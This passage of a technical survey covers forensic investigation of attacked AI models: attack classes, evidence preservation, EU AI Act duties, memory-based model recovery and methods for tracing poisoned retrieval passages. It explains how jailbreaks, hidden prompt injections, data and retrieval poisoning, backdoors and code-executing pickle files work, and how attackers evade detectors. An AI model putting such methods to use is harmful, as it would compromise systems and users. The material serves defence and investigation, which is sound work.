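# Forensic analysis of AI models after an attack: evidence, attack reconstruction and testing of the repaired model

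## What an investigation of an attacked model must establish

AI forensics is the investigation of an AI system after an incident. It differs from ordinary debugging mainly in its standard of proof, because a court, a regulator or the other party to a contract may contest the findings. After an attack, someone has to work out what the attacker did to the model, repair the damage and decide whether the model can go back into use. The phrase is also used in an unrelated sense, for the use of AI in conventional digital forensics, such as detecting faked video. In *Towards AI forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2023) call that "AI for digital forensics" and distinguish it from "digital forensics for AI", which is the one that deals with attacked models.

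Baggili and Behzadan (2019) named the field in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*. They expected failures to multiply as AI spread faster than safety research could keep up, and they wanted methods of investigation whose results a court would accept. Schneider and Breitinger, in *AI Forensics* (2020) and again in their 2023 paper, asked more specifically whether an AI system caused an incident and why. They had in mind systems that somebody built or altered to do harm. In one of their worked cases, a drone films soccer matches, and an attacker has trained its vision component to recognise a particular player by her jersey number so that the drone can drop on her and make it look like an accident. By 2026 the literature was fragmented, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, proposed organising it by what the investigator can access.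 They have not yet tested their scheme on a body of real investigations.

The 2019 definition covers evidence about "failures in AI-enabled systems". In *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces that each stage of an AI system's life leaves behind, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) object that this omits systems that never failed but still hold evidence, such as a chatbot that a criminal used as a tool. The objection also applies to attacked models. A model with a hidden malicious behaviour that nobody has triggered has not failed, but an investigator would still want to know about the behaviour.

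### What there is to attack

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which a program works through an enormous collection of examples, the training data, and gradually adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the examples. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much smaller round of training that adapts a finished model to a particular task.

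The weights stay fixed in ordinary use. All other information the model uses comes from its input context, the text that the application assembles for each request. This includes the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the application), the user's message, earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents the application adds. Many applications fetch those documents from a retrieval store, a collection that the system searches for passages relevant to the user's question. Some also let the model call tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, and feed the results back into the context. A system that works in this loop is called an agent.

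For an investigator, the important difference is how long each part lasts. The context is gone when the request ends, unless someone logged it. A planted document stays in the retrieval store until someone removes it, and a change to the weights is present in every conversation until someone retrains or replaces the model.

### The attack classes and their traces

Several kinds of attack do not change the model's weights. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack catalogue of the US standards agency NIST, mentions stop signs that vision systems misread as speed limit signs. Nothing in the system changes, so the altered input is the main evidence, and there may be little to examine if nobody kept it.

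A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character. Others encode the request in a format such as base64, which the model can decode but its safety training did not cover. Traces of a jailbreak are in the conversation log, under the attacker's own account.

Prompt injection differs in that the user is often the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or a file, and the model follows them. This works because a language model receives instructions and data together as one stretch of text. An investigator would look in the logged context, the outside page, and the record of any tools the model called afterwards. The injected text may not look like an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues describe injections that are placed in invisible parts of a page, encoded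 in base64, or used only to send the model to another page that contains the real instructions.

In retrieval poisoning, the attacker plants a document in the retrieval store, written so that the search will return it for certain questions. The document can contain instructions or just false statements. The Phantom attack, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, needs only one planted document to cause a range of harmful outputs. The store keeps a copy of the document. Upload records may show who put it there, and retrieval logs may show which users' questions brought it up.

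The remaining attacks change the model itself. Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples to change what a model learns. An attacker can do this without breaking into the developer's systems. Publishers of training sets often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and put new material there before the developer downloads it. Staeves and colleagues sort the traces by when the attack happened. An attack before the developer acquired the data leaves evidence in the raw data, the storage and the access logs. A later attack leaves evidence in the differences between the raw and the prepared data, and in the programs that prepared it.

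A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a word, a phrase or a pattern in an image. Poisoned training data is a common way to plant one, though an attacker who controls the training code or the weights can do it too. Someone must then present the trigger to the model. Vassilev and colleagues note that, among attacks on predictive models, only backdoors require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. An investigator can therefore look for traces in both the training records and the usage logs. However, backdoors in a base model can survive further fine-tuning and even extra safety training by the company that adopts it.

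Finally, an attacker can target the model file directly instead of interfering with training. Edwards (2022) lists injecting malware into the file and replacing the authentic model with a malicious one. Conventional forensics works well against these attacks. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, will almost certainly change if even one bit of the file changes. Investigators can therefore detect tampering by comparing the file's hash with that of the developer's original, provided someone recorded it. They may also be able to find where a swap happened by examining the deployment pipeline, the automated process that carries the model to the servers.

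The classes are easy to confuse from the outside. Researchers have shown that poisoned feedback data can plant a trigger word that works as a universal jailbreak, making the model comply with any forbidden request. In the conversation log, this would look as if a user had stumbled on a clever phrase, but the poisoning has changed the model's weights, and the repair has to be made there too.

### The questions to answer

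An investigation has to establish whether there was an attack, how it entered, what it changed, who else was affected, and whether the repair works. A 2019 list by Baggili and Behzadan overlaps with this one. It covers the sequence of events, whether malice was involved, who was responsible, where the failure happened, and whether anyone could have prevented it. It omits other victims and the repair, which are both urgent after an attack.

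The entry point matters because deleting a poisoned document achieves little if the attacker can upload another. The kind of repair that could work depends on what the attack changed, since cleaning the retrieval store will not fix altered weights. The number of other victims varies widely with the type of attack. A jailbreak may affect one conversation, while a planted document may affect everyone whose question retrieved it, and a poisoned base model may affect every company that built a product on it. An attacker who learns how the fix works can try to get around it, so before anyone relies on the repaired model again, it needs testing against new attacks, and its owner needs criteria for returning it to service.

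Some of these questions are much easier to answer than others. Staeves and colleagues judged whether existing techniques can answer particular investigative questions from particular artifacts. Established methods can show whether someone replaced the model during deployment and what actions an AI system took. Finding alterations in training data requires adapted methods, because there is too much data for people to read and automated anomaly detection is still too unreliable. Working out how given data affected the resulting model requires techniques that don't exist yet. These ratings are forensic specialists' judgements rather than experimental results. By this assessment, the link between training data and behaviour is the hardest to establish, and investigators need to establish it in a poisoning case.

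### The possibility that nobody attacked

A model can steer people toward a bad investment because someone poisoned it or because it is bad at giving financial advice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore include in their list of root causes the null hypothesis that the model works as its developers built it and produces the harmful output without an attacker.

A backdoor detector cannot settle whether a model was attacked, because models that nobody has tampered with can have backdoors too. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines models that developers trained in the standard way on clean data. The paper informally defines a natural backdoor as a fixed change that an attacker can apply to any input, such as a patch pasted onto a picture, which makes the model assign the input to the wrong class even though its content is still obvious to a human.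 The paper shows examples in two standard image classifiers, VGG16 and DenseNet-161, and argues that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts. A detector may therefore flag a clean model because it has found a natural weakness. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoor detection, offers a link between such weaknesses and false alarms as a hypothesis.

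A trigger that works is evidence of a weakness, but it doesn't establish whether anybody planted it. To show that somebody did, the investigator needs evidence beyond the model's behaviour, such as poisoned examples in the training set, an unexplained edit in the data pipeline, or a file whose hash doesn't match. Staeves and colleagues reach much the same view by considering how models are trained. Developers still choose training settings largely by trying many and keeping the most successful, so a given choice doesn't reliably indicate intent, and investigators can rarely tell from behaviour alone whether a property is deliberate.

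An attacker can also find and exploit a natural weakness in a model that nobody has tampered with. An investigator who searches the training data for poison will then find none, because the evidence of the attack is in the inputs.

Continuing to consider the possibility that there was no attack takes time, during which a real attacker may still have access. Ruling it out early is also risky, because investigators who have already decided that there was an attack can probably find a suspicious-looking document in any large retrieval store, delete it, and then see the behaviour return.

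### Why access changes the answer

What an investigator can establish depends on their access to the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels. White-box access means holding the weights and the training records, typically as the model's developer. Grey-box access means holding only the logs and the deployment components: the prompts, the retrieval store and the record of tool calls. Companies that run a product on someone else's model usually have this level of access, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider it the most common in practice. Black-box access means seeing only inputs and outputs, as an outside regulator often does. Real cases fit these levels less neatly, and an investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompt.

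(The same words have other meanings nearby. Vassilev and colleagues use them for how much the attacker knows. For Schneider and Breitinger, a grey box is a compiled model whose memory the investigator can watch while it runs.)

An invented case, which closely follows one that Dehghantanha and Homayoun use throughout their paper, shows what difference access makes. A bank runs a customer assistant on a language model that an outside developer supplied and fine-tuned. The bank wrote the system prompt, filled the retrieval store with product documents, and connected a tool that can carry out transactions that pass the bank's policy checks. Over several weeks the assistant begins to recommend an investment product that turns out to be fraudulent. Eventually it makes a transfer that no customer authorised. The cause might be poisoned fine-tuning data, a planted document, a prompt injection, a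 recent model update, a flaw in the tool's authorisation, or simply a bad model.

The bank has grey-box access. It finds a suspicious document in the retrieval store and tests it by replaying the recorded incident under controlled conditions. The document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and according to the logs, the policy checks ran as configured. The bank can conclude with medium confidence that its own components do not fully explain the incident. It suspects the model but cannot inspect its internals, so it cannot tell whether the model was poisoned or is merely faulty.

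The developer uses training-data attribution, a family of methods that estimate which training examples most influenced an output, to link the recommendations to a set of poisoned fine-tuning examples. It reports this link with high confidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that such methods give indications, not proof, and that in large models they are approximate and hard for outsiders to reproduce. That caveat deserves some weight here because only the developer can run the analysis, and it has an obvious stake in the result.

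The regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the bank hands over. It builds a surrogate, a second model that imitates the assistant's observed behaviour, and shows that the harmful recommendations were systematic. But a surrogate reproduces outputs whatever their cause, so the regulator cannot use it to tell whether altered weights or malicious input produced them. The regulator then learns that the developer has updated the model since the incident, so it can no longer test the version that did the harm. It therefore has low confidence in its conclusion about the cause.

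Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose grading each claim in the final incident report by the access the investigator had, so that readers do not extend their confidence in the developer's finding to the regulator's. Grading does not solve the underlying problem that the bank noticed the harm first while the developer holds the evidence that best explains it. The bank can secure its own logs and documents, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. It has to ask the developer for the weights and the training data, and the industry has no standard procedure for making or answering such a request.

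## Collecting and preserving the evidence

Some evidence of an attack on a model disappears within a fraction of a second, while other evidence lasts for years on a server that the victim has no right to inspect. Under RFC 3227, a 2002 digital forensics guideline, investigators first collect the evidence that will disappear soonest, so memory comes before disks and disks come before archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a version of this rule for AI systems. Its layers follow the path from a single request back to the model's training, because evidence decays at very different speeds along that path.

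### What disappears first

The nine layers, from most to least volatile, are:

1. Accelerator memory. The accelerator is the GPU or similar chip that runs the model. Its memory holds the intermediate numbers of the computation, including the key-value cache, where a language model keeps its working results for text it has already processed. These could show what the model was computing when it produced the harmful output, but the next request may overwrite them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call recovery "largely aspirational" with current tools.
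2. The assembled context, meaning the exact text the model received. It is the most direct evidence of a prompt injection or a poisoned document, but it vanishes with the request unless the application logged it.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit. These show what an agent sent out and what came back, for instance the wording of a web page at that moment. Only a capture that was already running will have recorded them.
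4. Host memory, the ordinary RAM of the machine that serves the model. It can show which components were loaded and what state the agent software was in. A restart wipes it, and existing tools are poor at interpreting the data structures of AI software.
5. Serving logs. Requests, responses and routing decisions give a timeline and may identify other victims. The usual problem is that nobody switched logging on.
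6. The retrieval store. It may still contain the planted document. It changes whenever somebody adds, removes or re-indexes documents, and the attacker may be one of the people doing so.
7. Agent records, meaning saved tool calls and the agent's accumulated memory. They show what the agent did and whether it stored a malicious instruction for later. They exist only if the agent software writes them.
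8. Weights and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). They can show whether the model itself carries the behaviour and, if there are several checkpoints, roughly when it appeared. They are stable, though a developer may retire an old version.
9. Training data and the records of how the developer prepared and used it. This layer lasts longest and is often the best evidence of where poison came from.

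The order is a rough guide. If a company keeps its logs for a year but updates its retrieval store every hour, it should copy the store first. An engineer's natural reaction to a misbehaving service is to restart it, but restarting destroys the fourth layer and most of what is left of the first.

### Who holds the evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the term "volatility-reachability inversion" for a mismatch between how long evidence lasts and who can reach it. The bank in the earlier example can have the first three layers on the list only if somebody set up the recording before the attack. The developer holds the last two, which would best show whether the model was poisoned. That leaves the bank with the logs, documents and agent records in the middle of the list.

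The developer may face the same difficulty if it fine-tuned another company's base model, because it would have its own fine-tuning data but probably not the data used to train the base model.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise asking the provider for evidence early, before an update makes the behaviour harder to reproduce. If the provider does not cooperate, they recommend noting the missing evidence in the final report.

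### Keeping it intact

Investigators normally protect evidence against later challenges by keeping a chain of custody, a record of who held each item, when, and what they did with it. This is easy for a file that doesn't change. The investigator computes a hash when acquiring the file, signs the hash, stores the file where nobody can overwrite it, and logs every transfer. This procedure works well for weights and datasets, even very large ones. Dehghantanha and Homayoun would add an AI bill of materials, which lists the models, datasets and software that make up a system.

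A hash shows only that a file has not changed since someone hashed it. If the attacker altered the weights on Monday and the investigator hashed them on Tuesday, the hash will match the altered weights.

Retrieval stores and agent memories are harder to preserve because they keep changing. The investigator has to take a snapshot, a complete copy made at a known time, along with the logs and the configuration in use at that time. The copy should include the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the search uses to compare documents with questions, because recomputing them later with different software may change which documents a question brings up. A snapshot shows the store only as it was when the investigator arrived, which may be weeks after the incident. If the attacker has removed the planted document in the meantime, the investigator can find it only through older versions of the store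 or a record of deletions.

Even a complete set of evidence may not reproduce the incident, because language models usually generate each word partly at random and the same input can produce different outputs. The investigator therefore also needs to preserve the settings, including the random seed if the system recorded one, the state of any tools, and the rules that determined which model handled the request.

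The worst gap is the lack of proof of which model produced a given output. Suppose the bank has a transcript of a harmful recommendation and the developer supplies a properly hashed and signed file of weights. Nothing shows that those weights produced the recommendation. The transcript may include a version name, but the developer chose that name and can change the model behind it without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that the field needs "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving software that produced it. A provider could attach a signed record of these details to every response. Outsiders would still have to trust the provider to fill in the record honestly, and providers have no standard for producing one. Until they do, an investigator with only black-box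 access has to assume that the model under examination is the one that caused the harm.

### Examining a model file safely

An investigator who obtains a model file shouldn't simply load it, because loading some files runs a program. The best-known example is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which the PyTorch framework has long used for weights. A pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and some of these instructions call a named function with given arguments. In a normal file, these functions assemble arrays of numbers. An attacker can instead name a function that runs a system command, and the command will run when the file is loaded.

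Recent versions of PyTorch block unapproved functions by default, but users can turn this protection off, and plenty of older software lacks it. Other formats have similar weaknesses. For example, Keras, another framework, allows a model to include a layer made of arbitrary Python code. The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing no instructions. A safetensors file contains a header with the name, type, shape and position of each tensor (a multi-dimensional array of numbers), followed by the numbers themselves.

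The safe procedure is to hash the original, make a copy, and examine the copy on an isolated machine without running it, which is called static inspection. Python includes a tool that prints a pickle's instructions without executing them, so an investigator can see which functions the file would call. A weights file needs only a few functions for building arrays, so a reference to the operating system or the network is unlikely to have an innocent explanation.

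Automated scanners do the same job faster, but some check only for known dangerous functions and miss any others. An attacker can also put the malicious instructions early in the file and deliberately corrupt the rest. The instructions then run before loading fails, and a scanner that expects a complete file may stop without a warning. It's safer to reject every function that isn't on a short approved list.

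Investigators need to check more than the weights, because models often come with Python scripts and a template that arranges the conversation into the form the model expects. Someone who edits the template can insert a hidden instruction into every conversation without changing the weights.

The investigator next compares the model with a known-good copy. If the hashes match, no further comparison is needed. If they don't, the investigator can compare the tensors one by one. Tiny differences everywhere may only mean that someone converted the numbers to a less precise format. Larger differences throughout the model suggest further training. A few changed tensors in an otherwise identical file suggest a deliberate edit, though some legitimate fine-tuning methods also change only some layers.

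The known-good copy has to come from somewhere the attacker could not reach. If the model was poisoned before release, no such copy exists, and the hashes match because the poisoned file is the one the developer published.

People use "malicious model" both for a file that contains malware and for a model whose weights encode malicious behaviour, and an investigator has to distinguish the two. Malware is code that attacks the computer that loads the file, for example to steal passwords, and the model may otherwise work normally. Static inspection can find the malware, and copying only the weights into a safetensors file produces a copy without it. A backdoor is learned behaviour, stored in the same kind of numbers as everything else the model has learned, so a virus scanner has no code to match and conversion to a safer format copies the backdoor too. Finding it requires analysing the weights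 or testing the model's behaviour.

The two can also occur together. Malicious loading code could change the weights in memory, so that the running model has a backdoor that the weights on disk lack.

### Recovering the model that was running

The running model can also differ from the stored file for innocent reasons. Some systems keep training after deployment, which is called online learning. Apple's Face ID, for example, retrains on new pictures when a user enters the correct PIN. Each device therefore has its own weights, which match no copy held by the manufacturer. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents AiP, a tool that rebuilds a model from the memory of the machine running it. The paper adds that a stored copy may also be encrypted or kept on a server in another country. Attaching analysis software to the live system is risky because a crash could destroy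 the evidence.

AiP takes two memory images as input, one of the computer's main memory and one of the GPU's. In the experiments, an existing forensic tool called LiME captured the main memory image. A debugging feature produced the GPU image by stopping the process and writing out the contents of its GPU memory. This feature depends on a communication channel that NVIDIA's software opens when the process starts, so investigators may not be able to use it on every seized machine.

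In the first phase, AiP finds the model object, the data structure that describes the whole network. It uses the operating system's list of running processes to find the Python process, and within it locates Python's garbage collector, which tracks objects so that it can free unused memory. AiP then searches the tracked objects for one with the features that any neural network must have, such as a set of layers with names and shapes.

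The second phase recovers the tensors that contain the weights. Starting from the model object, AiP goes through the layers and records the name, shape and number of elements that each tensor should have. It then searches memory for matches and discards false candidates. Some have broken pointers (a pointer is a stored memory address), and others are leftovers that the program had released but not yet overwritten. For one large network in TensorFlow, the other framework in the study, AiP filtered out 849 invalid tensors. Tensors in GPU memory are harder to recover because they are stored as long runs of numbers, with no markers to show where one tensor ends and the next begins. AiP needs images of both main memory and GPU memory because it uses pointers in main memory to find where each tensor starts on the GPU, and rejects a candidate if its pointer doesn't lead to a valid region of GPU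 memory.

Rehosting, the third phase, turns the recovered pieces into a working model on the investigator's computer. The old pointers don't work there because they refer to addresses on another machine. AiP creates an empty model with the same structure, copies each block of numbers into a standard Python array, and uses the framework to convert the arrays into the new model's tensors.

Oygenblik and colleagues tested AiP on five kinds of network, four for images and one for film reviews, in three versions each of PyTorch and TensorFlow. AiP recovered every layer and weight of all 30 models, and each rehosted model had exactly the same test accuracy as the original. Equal accuracy is a fairly coarse check, but a misplaced tensor would probably have changed it. Recovery took about one to eleven minutes in PyTorch and 17 minutes to six hours in TensorFlow, where the links between model and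 tensors are looser.

They also took ten snapshots of two image models during training, five minutes apart. Poisoned data entered at the fifth snapshot and stopped after the eighth. The attack success rate rose from almost zero to about 98 percent in one model and 100 percent in the other. Overall accuracy barely changed, so ordinary monitoring would not have detected the attack. The backdoor was still present in the last two snapshots, after training had returned to clean data. In such a case, an investigator can still find the effect of the poisoning in memory after it has stopped.

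### The traffic-sign simulation

Another experiment simulates a full investigation into the crash of a self-driving car that had kept learning on the road and misread a traffic sign. One investigator can only query the model and uses AEVA, a black-box backdoor detector. A second investigator recovers the model with AiP and uses Neural Cleanse, a white-box detector that searches for an unusually small change that makes a model assign any image to one class.

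Oygenblik and colleagues trained two kinds of image network on new batches of traffic-sign pictures. They used four types of trigger and, in each run, poisoned 0, 6, 10 or 16 percent of the new images to make the model see a speed limit sign. This gave 32 models, 24 poisoned and eight clean. Neural Cleanse flagged the speed limit class in all 24 poisoned models and nothing in the clean ones. (The paper's text gives 32 correct detections, but its table shows 24.) AEVA found none of the backdoors. Its highest anomaly score for the speed limit class was 2.57, below the 4.0 needed to raise an alarm. AEVA took 41 to 58 hours per model, compared with about an hour and a half for Neural Cleanse, not counting AiP's recovery time.

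Neural Cleanse raised four false alarms, all on poisoned models, where it flagged a second class (stop signs or background) in addition to the correct one. The researchers dismissed these alarms because the reconstructed trigger for the correct class, speed limit signs, was much smaller. But they already knew which class the attack targeted, and an investigator in a real case would have to rely on comparing trigger sizes without knowing that.

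The result is strong evidence that recovering the model was worthwhile here, but weaker evidence about detectors in general, because the experiment compares only one white-box method with one black-box method and always uses the same target class. Some of the backdoors also barely worked. In one poisoned model, the trigger succeeded only 1.3 percent of the time, yet Neural Cleanse still flagged the speed limit class. The method may be very sensitive, or it may have detected some effect of the poisoned training other than the trigger. Runs with other target classes would have helped distinguish these explanations.

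In the scenario, the investigator then searches the roads near the crash for a sign with a mark like the reconstructed trigger. Finding one would suggest that somebody used the weakness. To show that the weakness arose after deployment, the investigator could run the same test on the manufacturer's original model, which is available.

### Where memory recovery stops

AiP relies on the model running on a standard framework whose internal structures nobody has disguised. It targets the lowest levels of the software, which are difficult to change without breaking everything above them, so simple tricks like renaming the layers don't defeat it. Oygenblik and colleagues concede that someone could defeat it by rewriting the framework, the GPU driver and the interface between them. Each new framework needs its own search component, although supporting another version of the same framework took only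 three to five extra definitions. AiP also needs complete memory images. Some systems keep models in secure enclaves, protected regions of memory that other software cannot read, so an investigator would first have to extract the data.

These results are consistent with the description of accelerator memory as nearly unrecoverable, because weights stay in GPU memory as long as the model is loaded, but the intermediate results of a particular request do not. AiP can output the buffer that holds the network's input, which may help with the most recent request, but it does not reconstruct earlier ones.

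It isn't clear how well the method would work on large language models. The biggest network in the tests had about 95 million weights, while large language models have billions, often divided among several GPUs. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) analyses the artifacts of Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three programs that people use to run language models on their own computers. These programs differ from AiP's test cases. Llama.cpp, for instance, is written in C and C++, so there would be no Python garbage collector to search. But most language models don't retrain themselves during use, so a stored copy is more likely to match the model that was running.

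### What the law requires

Much of the evidence in the nine layers exists only if someone decided in advance to keep it. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 will require companies to keep some of this evidence if their systems count as high-risk. These are mainly systems for certain sensitive uses, such as assessing credit, and safety components of regulated products. Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify three relevant duties. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, in enough detail to reconstruct how the system functioned. Under the Act as adopted, Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 26 requires a company that uses such a system to inform the provider and the authorities if it identifies a serious incident.

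None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For years, investigators may therefore encounter high-risk systems that were not legally required to keep logs.

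The duty to report serious incidents, in Article 73, has a different starting date. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the amendment kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, which applies to Article 73. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Two days is rarely enough to find the cause of a poisoned model's behaviour, but the provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

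Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate without delay and take corrective action, but the provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining the only copy of a suspect model to see whether the behaviour goes away would clearly require notice first. Hashing the weights and experimenting on a copy should not, because the original stays unchanged. The wording concerns investigations, so it is less clear how it applies to an emergency repair, such as deleting a planted document while customers are still receiving it. Taking a snapshot before the repair would at least preserve the evidence the authorities need.

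It is unclear how many systems Article 73 currently covers, because it applies to high-risk systems and the amendment postponed the rules that define them. Legal commentators are also unsure how far the Act's reporting duties extend. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Article 73 might not cover the bank's assistant at all, since the financial uses on the high-risk list are credit assessment and the pricing of life and health insurance, not investment advice.

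The Act also limits the reporting duty to "serious" incidents, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). These involve harms such as death, serious damage to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights. A company that discovers a backdoor before anyone has triggered it would normally have nothing to report under Article 73.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate obligations, and the Commission accepts a voluntary code of practice as a way of meeting them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, companies that sign the code commit to tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release.

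The amendment that delayed the logging rules also gave the EU's AI Office powers to secure evidence that a victim can't reach. For AI systems under its supervision, the Office can order a company to provide access to the system and to retain whatever data and documents the Office considers necessary. It can also inspect premises, copy records, and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses an inspection. The bank can't compel its developer to do any of this, so if the developer ignores its request, the bank's best option may be to alert an authority that can order preservation before the next update replaces the model.

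## Tracing a harmful output to text the model read

Once the bank has its logs and a snapshot of its retrieval store, it can start with the passages that the assistant retrieved for the customer's question, since these are the easiest to check. It looks for the passage, or the words within a passage, that led to the harmful answer. There are usually no more than a few dozen passages, and unlike with training data, the bank can easily remove some and see whether the answer changes.

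### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out attribution. The investigator deletes one passage, runs the model again, and restores the passage before deleting the next, so fifty passages take fifty extra runs. If the answer changes or becomes much less probable without a passage, that passage influenced the answer.

Removing one passage at a time fails to reveal the source of a harmful output when poisoned passages make the same false claim. Suppose a customer asks an assistant whether deposit insurance covers the Harbour Fund, an invented product. The system retrieves five passages. A lists the fund's fees, B explains deposit insurance, and C correctly states that the insurance excludes investment funds. An attacker planted D and E, which both claim that the fund is fully insured, and the assistant repeats the claim. Removing A, B or C does not change the answer.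 Removing only D or only E doesn't change it either, because the other still makes the false claim, so the test flags none of the five passages.

Removing D and E together would expose them, but the investigator doesn't know which group to remove. Five passages have 32 possible subsets, and fifty have more than a quadrillion. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average contribution a passage makes when added, taken over every possible order of adding the passages. In the example, whichever of D and E comes first produces the false answer and the other adds nothing, so each scores one half and the honest passages score zero. These scores are right, but for long contexts it is only practical to estimate them from a sample of the orders.

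An alternative that takes less compute is to give the model each passage alone. D and E would each produce the false answer, so five runs would catch both. But this test misses both passages if they produce the false answer only in combination. For example, D might state that the fund is insured under the old rules but not the new ones, while E contains an instruction to answer under the old rules. Leave-one-out would find both passages in that case.

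*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on long documents with the same malicious instruction inserted five times. Each method had to pick the five most suspicious passages. With leave-one-out, 17 to 21 percent of the picks were malicious, and each case took 3 to 8 minutes. Sampled Shapley values reached 68 to 79 percent but took 7 to 17 minutes. Testing each passage by itself reached 94 to 98 percent in about five seconds, which isn't surprising, since every copy of the instruction worked on its own.

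### RAGForensics: asking a model to judge each passage

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the removal test with a judgement. Its system, RAGForensics, takes the question and the wrong answer that a user reported. It needs access to the whole retrieval store and permission to query the retriever, but it doesn't need access to any model's internals.

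RAGForensics first retrieves the five passages most similar to the question. It shows each one to a language model, together with the question and the wrong answer, and asks whether the passage is meant to induce that answer. This judge must ignore whether the answer is true, give a short explanation, and finish with yes or no. RAGForensics removes every passage that gets a yes and retrieves again, because other poisoned passages may have moved into the top five. It stops when it has five passages that the judge considers harmless. Because the judge reads each passage separately, neither D nor E can mask the other.

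The tests used three public question-answering collections with millions of passages each, and 50 incidents for every combination of collection and attack. For each question, the attackers planted five passages containing either false statements or instructions. RAGForensics wrongly flagged at most 2.7 percent of the clean passages and missed at most 3.2 percent of the poisoned ones. Deleting the flagged passages cut the attack success rate from 100 percent to zero on two collections and to between 6 and 12 percent on the third. However, removing a false passage doesn't guarantee that a good one replaces it, and after the deletions the system gave the correct answer in only 40 to 84 percent of cases.

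Zhang and colleagues tested two ways that an attacker who knows about the judge could try to fool it. One adds a sentence to the poisoned passage saying that the passage will induce the correct answer, and the other inserts the correct answer itself. Neither helped the attacker much, and accuracy stayed above 96 percent.

These tests turned out to be too easy. In *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), Zhang, Xin and colleagues, largely the same group, later tested RAGForensics on four attacks that make the assistant refuse to answer. It missed 54 to 87 percent of the poisoned passages on the two collections detailed in the main results. After the cleanup, the attacks still succeeded 55 to 97 percent of the time across five collections. The researchers attribute the failure to instructions in the poisoned passages, which mislead the model judging the passages as well as the assistant. This can happen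 whenever investigators use one language model to examine an attack on another.

### RAGOrigin: scoring passages three ways

The 2025 follow-up introduces RAGOrigin, which relies on measurements instead of a judge's opinion. To set how many passages to examine, it first ranks all passages in the store by similarity to the question. It then runs the model on five passages at a time, in order, until half of the batches tested have failed to produce the wrong answer. If the first two batches produce it and the next two don't, the search stops at 20 passages.

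Each of these passages gets three scores. The first is its similarity to the question, as the retriever measures it. The second is how well a small open model can predict the words of the question when given the passage, and the third is how well it can predict the words of the wrong answer. RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale and averages them. A clustering algorithm then divides the passages into two groups, so nobody has to choose a threshold, and RAGOrigin reports the group with the higher average as poisoned.

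A planted passage works only if it resembles the question closely enough for the retriever to find it and pushes the model toward the attacker's answer. An attacker who weakens either property to avoid detection also weakens the attack.

RAGOrigin wrongly flagged no more than 3 percent of honest passages and missed less than 1 percent of poisoned ones in tests of nine attacks on five collections. Each case took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs and cost at most $0.0004 in fees for the commercial model. Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew exactly how the method worked. They padded the poison with honest text, combined it with poison for a different question, or added a string of characters optimised to lower two of the three scores. Accuracy on one collection, Natural Questions, stayed at 97 percent or higher. It was also at least 96 percent against pairs of passages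 that only work together, though each passage in those pairs began with the target question, which would have kept its similarity scores high.

### AttnTrace: following the model's attention

AttnTrace uses information from inside the model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As it writes each token of an answer, components called attention heads, arranged in layers, assign weights to the earlier tokens. The weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the computation. Wang and colleagues average them for every token *i* in the retrieved text:

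a(i) = 1 / (L × H × M) × the sum of w(l, h, i, j)

Here w(l, h, i, j) is the weight that head *h* in layer *l* gives to token *i* while the model processes answer token *j*. The sum covers all L layers, all H heads per layer and all M tokens of the answer.

Averaging a(i) over a whole passage works fairly badly, for two reasons. The first is that attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, and the weights on the rest are mostly noise. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest values in each passage.

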